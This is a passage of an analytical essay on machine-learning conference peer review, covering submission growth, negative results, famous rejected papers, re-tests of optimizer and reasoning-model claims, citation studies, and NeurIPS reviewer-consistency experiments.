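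There is less evidence of wasted effort. *Beyond Journals* says that Hungarian researchers often have to turn conference papers into journal articles to get credit at home. But 77% of the top conference papers it examined had no journal article with the same title. Some authors may have changed the title, but the practice still seems far from universal. Lockwood makes a good argument about researchers splitting results across papers, but doesn't count how often it happens.

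### Could a conference change this alone?

IJCAI 2026 charged $100 for each additional paper by the same author and used the money to pay reviewers. Shaw and colleagues had predicted that the fee would probably fail. According to Leiphone, the share of papers on which no author had another submission rose from 25% to 40%. Even a small fee seems to affect how many papers researchers submit, although some may have taken their names off papers instead of submitting fewer, and an influx of first-time authors would also raise the share.

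But no conference controls *B*. Shaw and colleagues describe a loop in which rankings lead universities to count papers at selective conferences, faculty submit more to those conferences, and the conferences become more selective to keep their status. This keeps reviewers so busy that they have less time to judge colleagues by anything except a count. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, tried to break the loop by urging employers to judge candidates on three to five papers. Shaw and colleagues say this hasn't worked because funders and rankings kept rewarding quantity.

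A conference that acts alone also risks moving the problem to other conferences. *The Publication Choice Problem* (2025) models researchers who choose where to publish based on each venue's recent impact, which their choices then change. In such a system, a conference that loses prestige will lose submissions to its rivals, whose reviewers will have to read them.

Defenders of the conferences can reply that employers have good reason to count acceptances. A department with 300 applicants can't read 3,000 papers, and an acceptance means that several people who know the subject have read the work and found it good enough. Without that information, employers might rely on famous names, as Lipton feared. On this view, conferences shape careers because people trust their decisions, and a more reliable standard would let employers ask for two or three papers instead of ten. But the strength of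 this argument depends on how good the decisions are, and prestige can also sustain itself. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) points out that a venue whose papers attract more citations can keep its advantage simply because authors go where the citations are.

Employers could weaken the incentive without help from conferences. Shaw and colleagues mention the computer scientist John Hopcroft's suggestion to judge candidates on three papers drawn at random from their CVs. A candidate with only five papers, all strong, would always be judged on strong work. Adding five weak papers would cut the chance of drawing three strong ones to one in twelve.

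## The case for accepting a large volume of modest papers

Modest papers written for the wrong reasons can still be useful. A student who needs a line on a CV may report a small finding that saves another team a month of work. Defenders of a large literature also argue that nobody can reliably pick the important papers in advance, so a field that wants them has to accept many others.

They also attribute the growth in submissions to the growth in the number of authors. ICLR had 25 times as many authors in 2025 as in 2017, so to hold submissions at the 2017 level, each author would have had to contribute about a twenty-fifth as much. More authors also means more readers. If a field of 1,000 researchers grows into ten subfields of 1,000, the number of papers can rise tenfold without giving anyone more to read. That only works if people stay within their own subfields, and popular topics such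 as language models attract researchers from all of them.

### Small steps that add up

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) credits much of the field's speed to researchers tweaking each other's work. They share data and code and compete on common tasks, so anyone can try to improve the best existing method. Donoho thinks progress in computer vision, language processing and protein structure prediction would otherwise have been much slower, because far fewer people could have contributed.

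Seventy successive improvements of 1% double a system's performance (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.0), even though each would make a dull paper. But the gains have to be real and have to combine. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that in several contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, the winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Donoho's argument also supports sharing small improvements more than it supports accepting papers about them, because others can build on an improvement posted with its code whether or not a conference takes the paper.

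A stricter standard could also change what researchers work on. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman (2026) warns that when useful checks become universal requirements, authors put their effort into passing them and neglect theory and exploratory work. Machine learning has advanced by repeated small improvements, and she doubts that anyone can predict what would happen if the field suddenly required statistical significance.

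### What a failed experiment is worth

Karl and colleagues argue in detail for publishing work that conferences now turn away. They admit that some of their own papers were rejected for lacking competitive results. They begin with the usual null hypothesis that a new method does not predict significantly better than existing ones. A positive result rejects this hypothesis, and a negative result fails to reject it.

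Supporters of accepting more modest papers argue that reviewers judge significance by performance because performance is easier to measure. An interesting idea that only matches the best existing method therefore rarely gets published. Few people re-implement and compare old methods, since proposing a new one gives them a much better chance of acceptance. When beating existing methods takes a lot of computing power, groups without it are at a disadvantage however good their ideas are.

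Karl and colleagues would accept a paper about a new method that failed if the failure was surprising and the paper analyzed why it happened, or at least offered an intuition and some questions for others to pursue. They see little point in publishing obvious failures. When a paper shows that an established method does worse than people believed, they want reviewers to consider how deep the analysis goes and whether the flaw endangers applications already in use. Both kinds of paper would need careful experiments and code that others can run. Karl and colleagues also suggest reviewing in two rounds, with the results hidden in the first, so that reviewers judge the idea and the experimental design before they know whether the idea worked. Their standards are different more than lower, and they don't want negative results to make up most of the literature.

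Publishing failed ideas could save researchers a lot of time. Suppose five teams each spend two months on the same idea, and it fails every time. If the first team had published its failure, and the later teams had found the paper and believed it, they could have saved eight months between them, far more than the few hours needed to review the paper.

The examples in *Embracing Negative Results* support only part of its proposal. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues analyzed why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, struggle to learn from distant steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then designed a network to fix the problem, and it became a standard tool. The 1994 analysis examined a flaw in an established method, and Karl and colleagues concede that such papers are already easier to publish. They give no example of a failed new method that turned out to matter.

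A negative result can come from poor tuning or a bug rather than a flaw in the method. Supporters of publishing negative results answer that a small gain can just as easily come from lucky settings. That is true, but one working run with shared code shows that a method can work, while one failed run doesn't show that it can't. A convincing negative result therefore usually takes more experiments than a convincing positive one.

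Some venues already publish this work. NeurIPS has hosted "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop for unexpected failures, and the ICLR 2026 blog-post track invited ideas that researchers had tried without success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want the main conferences to add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, since reviewers inevitably let some flawed papers through. However, Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results had seen little activity in recent years. Researchers probably need credit for such papers as well as places to publish them.

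### Learning by writing a modest paper

A student can learn a lot by repeating someone else's experiment and writing up what happened. *ReproducedPapers.org* (2020) describes a website for sharing such write-ups, meant partly for teaching. The paper argues that the quality standards of existing venues discourage people from sharing light reproductions, such as partial results or tests of a method under different settings.

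One could reply that students learn from doing the work and getting comments on it, neither of which requires acceptance. A commenter on Reiter's post about language-processing conferences values reviewing because it helps the next generation improve, whether or not the reviewer recommends acceptance. This is a better argument for letting newcomers submit than for accepting their papers, since students barred from submitting get no reviews.

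### Picking the important papers in advance

Reiter says a conference can aim for precision, so that nearly every accepted paper is good, or for recall, so that nearly every good paper gets in. A conference that aims for recall should accept more papers and tolerate a lot of rubbish. He supports this with the Test-of-Time awards of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which honor papers that had a major impact over 10 or 25 years. None of the winners had received a best-paper award when they first appeared, and a master's student published one of the 2026 winners in a workshop for student research.

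That is good evidence that committees can't pick the top handful of papers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary acceptance decisions, because all the winners had already been published. The student's paper does suggest that venues with modest standards are worth having.

The psychologist Mastroianni, on the blog *Experimental History*, argues that science is a "strong-link problem", meaning that progress depends on the best work and that bad work hardly matters in the long run. Food safety is the opposite, since one poisonous product can kill people. If he is right, wrongly rejecting an important paper costs far more than wrongly accepting a useless one. Let *q* be the chance that a paper is important, *M* the cost of rejecting it if it is, and *K* the cost of accepting it if it isn't. A conference should then accept whenever

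*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *K*

If *M* is 20 times *K*, the conference should accept any paper with more than about a 5% chance of being important. If *M* and *K* are equal, it should require a 50% chance.

Nobody has measured *M* or *K*. Preprints make *M* smaller, because researchers can read a rejected paper and build on it. *K* grows with the literature if each extra acceptance makes good papers harder to notice. A reader of Mastroianni's post objects that science answers many small practical questions, for which average quality matters a great deal. An engineer choosing between two training methods needs the comparison to be right, even if neither paper is a breakthrough. So the strong-link argument works better against strict demands for significance than against strict demands for soundness.

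### Rejected papers that became influential

The computer scientist David Lowe developed SIFT, a method for recognizing objects by matching distinctive points in images. According to Lowe's account, which Yann LeCun quotes in *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, two leading computer vision conferences rejected early versions of the paper in about 1997 and 1998. One of them accepted a revised version as a poster in 1999, but by then Lowe had decided that the field wasn't interested and had turned to industrial uses. LeCun writes that the 2004 journal version became the most cited paper in the engineering sciences in 2005, and that the delay set computer vision back by several years. Lowe's dates suggest a delay of about two years before the first conference publication, and we have only his side of the story.

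Word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that similar words get similar lists, reached a main conference in the same year as its reported rejection. The story has been embellished in retelling. A forum post, *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, says that ICLR rejected the paper in 2013 with "strong reject" ratings and that it later won the NeurIPS Test of Time award. The bibliographic record lists the paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), as a workshop poster at that same ICLR. The award went to a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, which NeurIPS (then called NIPS) accepted in 2013. One reviewer called it "a good paper" in the reviews that NIPS published.

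Mamba is a language-model design whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with its square as in a standard transformer. ICLR rejected the paper in 2024. According to river's forum summary, *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, reviewers objected that it lacked a comparison with H3, a closely related model, and results on a standard benchmark for long sequences. The authors added the H3 comparison, in which Mamba performed better, but ICLR still rejected the paper. Another conference, COLM, accepted it later that year. Asking for a comparison with the closest baseline was reasonable, so the reviewers may have judged the submission correctly while underestimating the idea.

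People tell a similar story about knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, but there seems to be no public review record to check it against.

Stories about rejected papers that later became influential can't show how often reviewers reject important work, because people pick them after learning how the papers turned out. Suppose 10,000 submissions include 100 that will become influential, and the conference accepts a quarter of the total. If it chose at random, it would reject about 75 of the 100. If its reviewers recognized 90% of them, it would still reject 10, so even a good committee would produce such stories. To judge a committee, someone has to follow all the papers, accepted and rejected. The stories also leave out any author who gave up after a rejection, and those rejections would be the most harmful mistakes.

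### Publish everything, then filter

If reviewers can't pick the important papers in advance, a field could stop asking them to. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed that authors post papers on an open repository whenever they consider them ready. "Reviewing entities", which could be anything from an editorial board to a single person, would then choose papers, review them, and publish the reviews and ratings. Authors could request a review from only one entity at a time, though several could rate the same paper. Readers would set up alerts for papers approved by the entities they trust. Reviewers would build a public reputation, partly by spotting successful papers early.

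The philosophers Heesen and Bright made a similar proposal for all of science in 2020. They would abolish review before publication and let scientists decide when to share their work, as Danco (2020) reports in *Let's just get rid of peer review*. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht calls reviewing at ICML's scale "already meaningless" and objects that each attempted repair adds bureaucracy. He suggests that the fix may have to come from "spontaneous order", but doesn't describe what would replace the committees.

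Most machine-learning papers already appear as preprints, which is half of LeCun's plan. LeCun and Bengio founded ICLR in 2012 with what KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) called an experimental publication model. ICLR still makes its reviews public, but it accepts and rejects papers much as other machine-learning conferences do.

LeCun didn't expect a flood of terrible papers, because merely posting one would earn its author nothing. More than 40,000 papers reached arXiv in a single month, so he was at least too optimistic about the volume. Chopin, Gelman and colleagues (2012) pointed out that even arXiv doesn't let just anyone publish there.

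### Who would read it all?

The obvious objection is that readers have limited attention. *Drinking from the firehose?* (2025) recommends that academics write more and publish less. In *Too many machine learning papers?*, Fournier-Viger thinks readers can ignore the weak papers, and he tells them to look at the venue's reputation and the citation count. But a venue's reputation is useful only if someone has already filtered the papers, and new papers have no citations.

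Raffel suggests holding conferences that invite researchers whose work from the past year or so has proved important. Organizers could then judge work with hindsight, although readers would still have to find the good papers during that year.

AI could do more of the sorting. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder says he believes that language models now check soundness better than the average reviewer does. He proposes AI certificates of soundness, combined with recommendation feeds that researchers train on their own taste and that others can follow. A feed that recommended 2% of the papers accepted by the three main conferences in 2026 would cut skimming time from about 660 hours to about 13. That saving is worthwhile only if the feed rarely drops an important paper, and Wilder does not test whether it would. He also worries that a few similar models could impose one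 taste on the whole field, so he wants many competing feeds.

AI summaries make each paper quicker to read, but a summary can repeat an unsound paper's mistakes. Someone, or some program, still has to check the experiments. LeCun accepts that some papers would get no reviews, and he expects rivals to examine any that attract interest. That could reduce the reviewing workload, but researchers whose papers were ignored would get no feedback.

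Famous authors would probably gain the most. In *Peer reviewing in ML*, Yildiz reports from a talk on reviewing that experiments comparing reviews with hidden and visible author names found a bias toward top authors and universities. Gelman (2020), in *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla*, favors review after publication but acknowledges that anonymous review can let outsiders in and keep insiders out.

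LeCun says the main issue with his proposal is that readers might overlook little-known authors. In one of his own stories, such an author publishes an idea that nobody notices for years, until a prominent researcher reinvents it and gets the citations. LeCun thinks open comments would correct the credit, but someone has to know about the first paper to comment on it. He answers the complaint that readers would ignore unknown authors entirely by saying, "Perhaps, but at least they will be published." But most unknown authors can already post a preprint. A conference also assigns their paper to about three readers, who usually don't know who wrote it.

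## What re-tests and citation studies show about the value of papers

How many papers conferences should accept depends partly on how much the papers add. Researchers have studied this by re-testing claimed improvements under fair conditions, tracking citations, and trying to work out which innovations made AI systems better. Their results suggest that a typical paper adds less than claimed, but they give much weaker support to the idea that the field would learn more from fewer papers.

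### Faster than a badly tuned baseline

In one of the best-known early re-tests, from 2019, Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products, all presented at leading conferences. They could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort, and simple older methods beat 6 of those. Another, by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim in 2020, covered metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar images close together. When every method had the same network and equally careful tuning, the newest methods and much older ones performed about equally well.

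A more recent re-test covers optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, a variant of Adam. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten rivals whose inventors claimed faster training. The inventors claimed that eight of these were twice as fast as AdamW and that one was three times as fast, yet few developers of large models had switched.

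Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time and repeated the process until nothing improved any further. They did this for models with 130 to 520 million parameters, then used the pattern in the best settings to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion. They also varied the amount of training text, from one to eight times what researchers usually consider optimal for a model's size. If *D* is the amount of text an optimizer needs to reach a given error in predicting unseen text, then

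speedup = *D*(AdamW) / *D*(rival)

No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rivals were about 1.1 times as fast, and their models were no better at practical tasks. Across ten standard tests, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the model trained with Muon, a leading rival, averaged 67.0%.

The claims were inflated mainly because the baseline was weak. At least five earlier papers had compared their optimizer with AdamW running on settings borrowed from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that, for a small model, changing only the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) made this baseline up to twice as fast.

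Suppose AdamW needs 20 billion words of text with the borrowed settings and 10 billion with a good learning rate, while a new optimizer needs 9 billion. Its inventors can truthfully report that it is 2.2 times as fast (20/9), but it is only 1.1 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW (10/9). Almost all of the reported gain comes from AdamW's poorly chosen learning rate. A reviewer who reads only the paper can't see this, because finding the better learning rate takes experiments.

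The paper introducing one optimizer, Soap, did compare it with a separately tuned AdamW. It claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, the closest of the claims to what the re-test found.

Re-tests can also disreagree. In a similar comparison at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizer Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how much text the models processed between adjustments. They also tested no model above 1.2 billion parameters, and the developers of the far larger Kimi K2 did choose a variant of Muon.

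A gain that shrinks on re-testing can still be valuable. A speedup of 1.1 times saves about 9% of the training text, which would be worth about $9 million on a $100 million training run. It is unclear whether the gain would hold in a run that large. Wen and colleagues extrapolate from their results to predict that, in one setting, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

### Thirty questions and a lucky run

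A gain can also come from chance. Many papers on reasoning test their models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. A language model's output is partly random, so its score changes with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8%.

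Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points, and a team tries five versions of a training method, none of which helps. If the team runs each version once and reports the best, it will find an average "gain" of about 5.8 points, because the highest of five random draws lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging each version over ten seeds cuts the false gain to about 1.8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for this reason. (More seeds don't add more questions, though, and 30 problems are a small sample of the mathematics a model might face.)

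They then re-tested published models on common software, with the best settings for each. The table gives some of the results as the percentage of problems solved, averaged over ten seeds, with the standard deviation. The first four models have 1.5 billion parameters and the last two have 7 billion.

| Model | How its developers trained it further | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
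| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | starting point | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker | worked solutions from a larger model | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

Eight of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested were versions of R1-Distill trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Only one of them, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across tests. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. FastCuRL did better on the 2024 problems, but its gain on the 2025 problems was not significant, which suggests that its developers had tuned it to the older test.

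Other gains held up well. Training on worked solutions, as with OpenThinker, helped on both years' problems. Reinforcement learning also helped when it started from a model without R1-Distill's earlier training in reasoning. One such model, Oat-Zero, scored 79% on a larger set of 500 problems, up from 64% before the reinforcement learning. Readers could not easily tell which of these papers reported a real advance and which mostly reported noise until someone repeated the tests.

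### Re-tests in 2026

Research on AI agents has similar problems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines studies of AI systems that improve themselves, including 26 that claimed to have made a system better at improving itself. Of the 23 that reported a relevant comparison, 22 found that the new system did better. Only 4 of the 26 compared the old and new systems from the same starting point and with the same budget.

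*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions and finds that the typical difference between two methods was too small for current tests to detect. The largest reported gains were big enough to detect, but they could be reproduced by adding one sentence to the instructions that exploited a flaw in how the tests scored answers. The gains disappeared when such flaws were removed. *Bad Genius* (2026) likewise reports that one method's 0.89% gain became a 0.44% loss under a modified test, although that paper was promoting a competing method.

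Two other results from 2026 are more favorable to published work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had an AI agent try to improve on 20 published baselines from scientific fields. The original researchers had already tuned 10 of the 20, and an agent that could only tune settings made a small fraction of the gains made by an agent that could change anything. Poor tuning is therefore not universal. The agent still found large improvements within 12 hours, in one case by replacing the main network, so many of the published methods were well short of what was possible.

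*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examines the practice of choosing settings by looking at the test data, which textbooks forbid. This inflates scores and makes comparisons unfair to researchers who don't do it. But when everyone does it, the ranking of the models rarely changes. Papers can therefore exaggerate their gains and still be mostly right about which method is better.

None of these studies drew a random sample of machine-learning papers. Researchers tend to re-test areas where they suspect a problem, so the failure rate across the whole field is probably lower. The 1 success in 8 for reinforcement learning is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate for conference papers generally.

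### Do large fields stop changing?

Re-tests cover one claim at a time. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, instead studied whether new ideas still spread in fields that publish many papers. They analyzed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, across 241 subjects.

They expected trouble partly because researchers in a crowded field struggle to concentrate on any one new idea. Overloaded readers also understand a new paper by relating it to famous work, so ideas that don't fit that work are harder to publish and less likely to be read.

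The citation data fit this theory. When electrical engineering had about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. The ranking of top papers was also more stable in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000.

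They also measured whether new papers disrupted earlier work. Count the later papers that cite a paper but none of its references (*a*), those that cite both (*b*), and those that cite only its references (*c*). The disruption score is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

A high disruption score means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. Chu and Evans report how the share of papers in the most disruptive 5% changes with the size of the field. They don't report the number of these papers, but multiplying the share by the total number of papers in the field gives a rough count.

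| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of highly disruptive papers falls steeply, but their number still rises. Going from 10,000 papers to 100,000 adds 240 highly disruptive papers, or about one for every 375 extra papers. This strongly supports the claim that additional papers add less and less, but not the claim that a larger literature contains less new work, although readers may miss more of it.

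Going by the table, ten separate fields with 10,000 papers each would produce about 3,600 highly disruptive papers, six times as many as one field of 100,000. If field size is the cause, dividing a large field into smaller communities could help more than cutting the number of papers.

In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe another explanation for concentrated citations that they can't rule out. A young field may try many directions until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, and that success then attracts more researchers. Concentrated citations would then be a result of progress rather than of the field's size. But they did find that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, and that even veteran researchers cited famous papers more as their field grew.

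Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that a widely reported decline in disruption scores over time came largely from references missing from the databases. A paper with no recorded references has *b* = *c* = 0, so it gets the maximum score as soon as anyone cites it. They were examining a different study, but the same flaw could affect the table above if references are missing more often for earlier years, when fields were smaller.

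Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects in the data, so the findings are relevant to machine learning. But the data end in 2014. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and replaced much of what researchers had been citing. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), treats deep learning as an exception because small labs can check new techniques themselves, so good ones spread quickly.

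That is plausible, though the transformer's success doesn't contradict the theory. Chu and Evans found that papers that became famous in the largest fields typically did so within a year, compared with nine years in small fields. A large field can still adopt an obvious breakthrough, but it may be worse at noticing ideas whose value takes several years to become clear. Quick successes can't show whether machine learning has that problem.

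Chu and Evans warn that limiting the number of papers without changing other incentives could push researchers away from novel work and toward safe work on familiar ideas. They would rather have the most prestigious venues set aside space for unfamiliar ideas, and have employers reward fewer, deeper papers.

### Two innovations and many small ones

Machine learning as a whole has advanced. Researchers often measure its algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year, which would compound to more than 200-fold in three years.

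Such estimates are indirect. Epoch AI, a research institute that uses the same framework, compares the trend in models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them, and attributes any improvement that computing power doesn't explain to better software. That improvement can come from better training data as well as new methods.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Claude's developer, Anthropic, also credits better algorithms with a large part of the recent rise in AI capabilities, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), which cites his post on X. Progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

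A field can progress fast without most of its papers contributing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each innovation contributed to the progress in language models between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier study had put at 22,000-fold. They trained small models with one innovation removed at a time and measured how much more computing power each needed. Most innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. They also trained older and newer designs at several sizes and extrapolated the difference to the much larger models of 2023.

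They could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs (the recurrent networks that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed) to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data contributed 3.7. Because gains multiply, shares have to be calculated with logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

Everything else they counted contributed a factor of about 2.6. Their total is well short of 22,000, but even if small innovations made up the whole difference, the two large ones would still account for about 72%.

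Gundlach and colleagues also found that small gains partly overlap. The separate effects of the innovations they tested multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but combining the innovations gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. This weakens Donoho's case for many small steps, since seventy 1% improvements that overlap like this would not double a system's performance.

The calculation has serious limits. It extrapolates very far from the models trained for it, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. It also leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into units, because the estimates for these were too uncertain. Other fields have progressed differently. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites 2013 work by Grace that found improvements in areas such as chess and physics simulation were usually incremental and formed a fairly smooth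 curve over time.

The accounting also assigns all the credit to the last step. The transformer's designers built on earlier papers about attention, a technique that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and on methods for training deep networks. Some of those papers would look like small contributions if measured alone. One of the two biggest gains, the better rule for dividing computing power, came from checking a published result. Kaplan and colleagues had published a rule in 2020 that led developers to make models too large for their training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022.

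Innovations can also be hard to recognize at first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times larger. By contrast, the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage as models grew. A university group that can afford only the small run would report about the same modest gain for either kind of method.

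### How much of the progress was published

Google researchers published the transformer at a conference in 2017, and the corrected rule for computing power also appeared in a public paper. Companies have since become more secretive. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

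Recent progress is therefore poor evidence for the value of the papers the main conferences accept. Company researchers may have relied heavily on published work, or they may have made most of the important advances themselves and never described them. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and the companies have little reason to say which papers helped.

### A typical paper and an average one

Fairly good evidence suggests that a typical paper adds little to performance. But value is so concentrated in a few papers that the average paper is worth much more than the typical one. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers, one of which is worth 10,000 units while each of the rest is worth 0.1. The average is then about 1.1 units, eleven times the value of a typical paper. Dropping half the papers at random would halve the reviewing, but it would also have a 50% chance of losing nearly all the value.

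None of this shows that the literature as a whole is too large. Chu and Evans offer some evidence that extra papers crowd out good ones, but their data are old and can't establish the cause.

Performance is also a narrow measure of a paper's worth. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers optimize their systems for the same metrics they use to judge progress. A higher score may therefore mean that a system improved on the test and little else, as FastCuRL's results suggest. Papers that explain why a method works may not improve performance at all.

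Su and colleagues report that authors' own rankings of their papers strongly predict later citations, so citations reflect at least some of what authors know about their work. But researchers also cite papers for a convenient dataset or an easily beaten baseline. The most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. The article is extremely useful, but its citations don't mean that it contains the field's most important idea.

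A paper that saves people from wasted work may score low on both measures. The optimizer re-test didn't introduce a new method or improve a benchmark. A company that read it and decided not to switch optimizers could have saved months of work without citing it.

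## Whether reviewers can pick the valuable papers, and what a lower acceptance rate would do

If a few papers hold most of the value, stricter acceptance standards help only if reviewers can recognize those papers. We have fairly good evidence on how often reviewers agree with each other, but much less on how often they are right.

### The same papers, judged twice

NeurIPS has run two consistency experiments, in which two independent committees judge the same submissions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first in 2014 as program chairs, and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers randomly into two groups, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the necessary subjects.

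The two committees finished reviewing 166 papers. They both accepted 22, both rejected 101 and disagreed on 43, or 26%. This was roughly what people expected: the two chairs had guessed 25% and 20%, and the median guess in a public forecast was about 30%. The result still drew a strong reaction, because it meant that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted (21 of 43 and 22 of 44). If each committee had chosen a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices.

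The "half" figure is based on only about 40 accepted papers per committee. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the share both committees would accept could be from 38% to a little over 60%.

In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%), compared with the 35% expected by chance. One accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with only 99 in common, so each again rejected about half of the other's choices. Their average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.55 in 2014. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but reviewing did not become noticeably less consistent.

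Many of the disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in 7%. The answers covered only about half of the disputed papers. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

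Nobody has published a third experiment at a main conference, so evidence about recent years is indirect. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used the spread of ICLR's public scores to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of the papers that received a decision, with no robust trend over those years. That range is probably a little too low, because the method underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the real committees had 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores date from after the reviewers had read each other's comments, which makes the reviewers look more consistent than they were.

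Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores when they studied ICLR ratings. They argue that an acceptance is less informative than it used to be, but they base this on first-round ratings, which reviewers give independently.

### Do high scores predict citations?

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree and still be wrong, for example if both chose the papers with the most references. So they also looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions seven years later.

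Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among those the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

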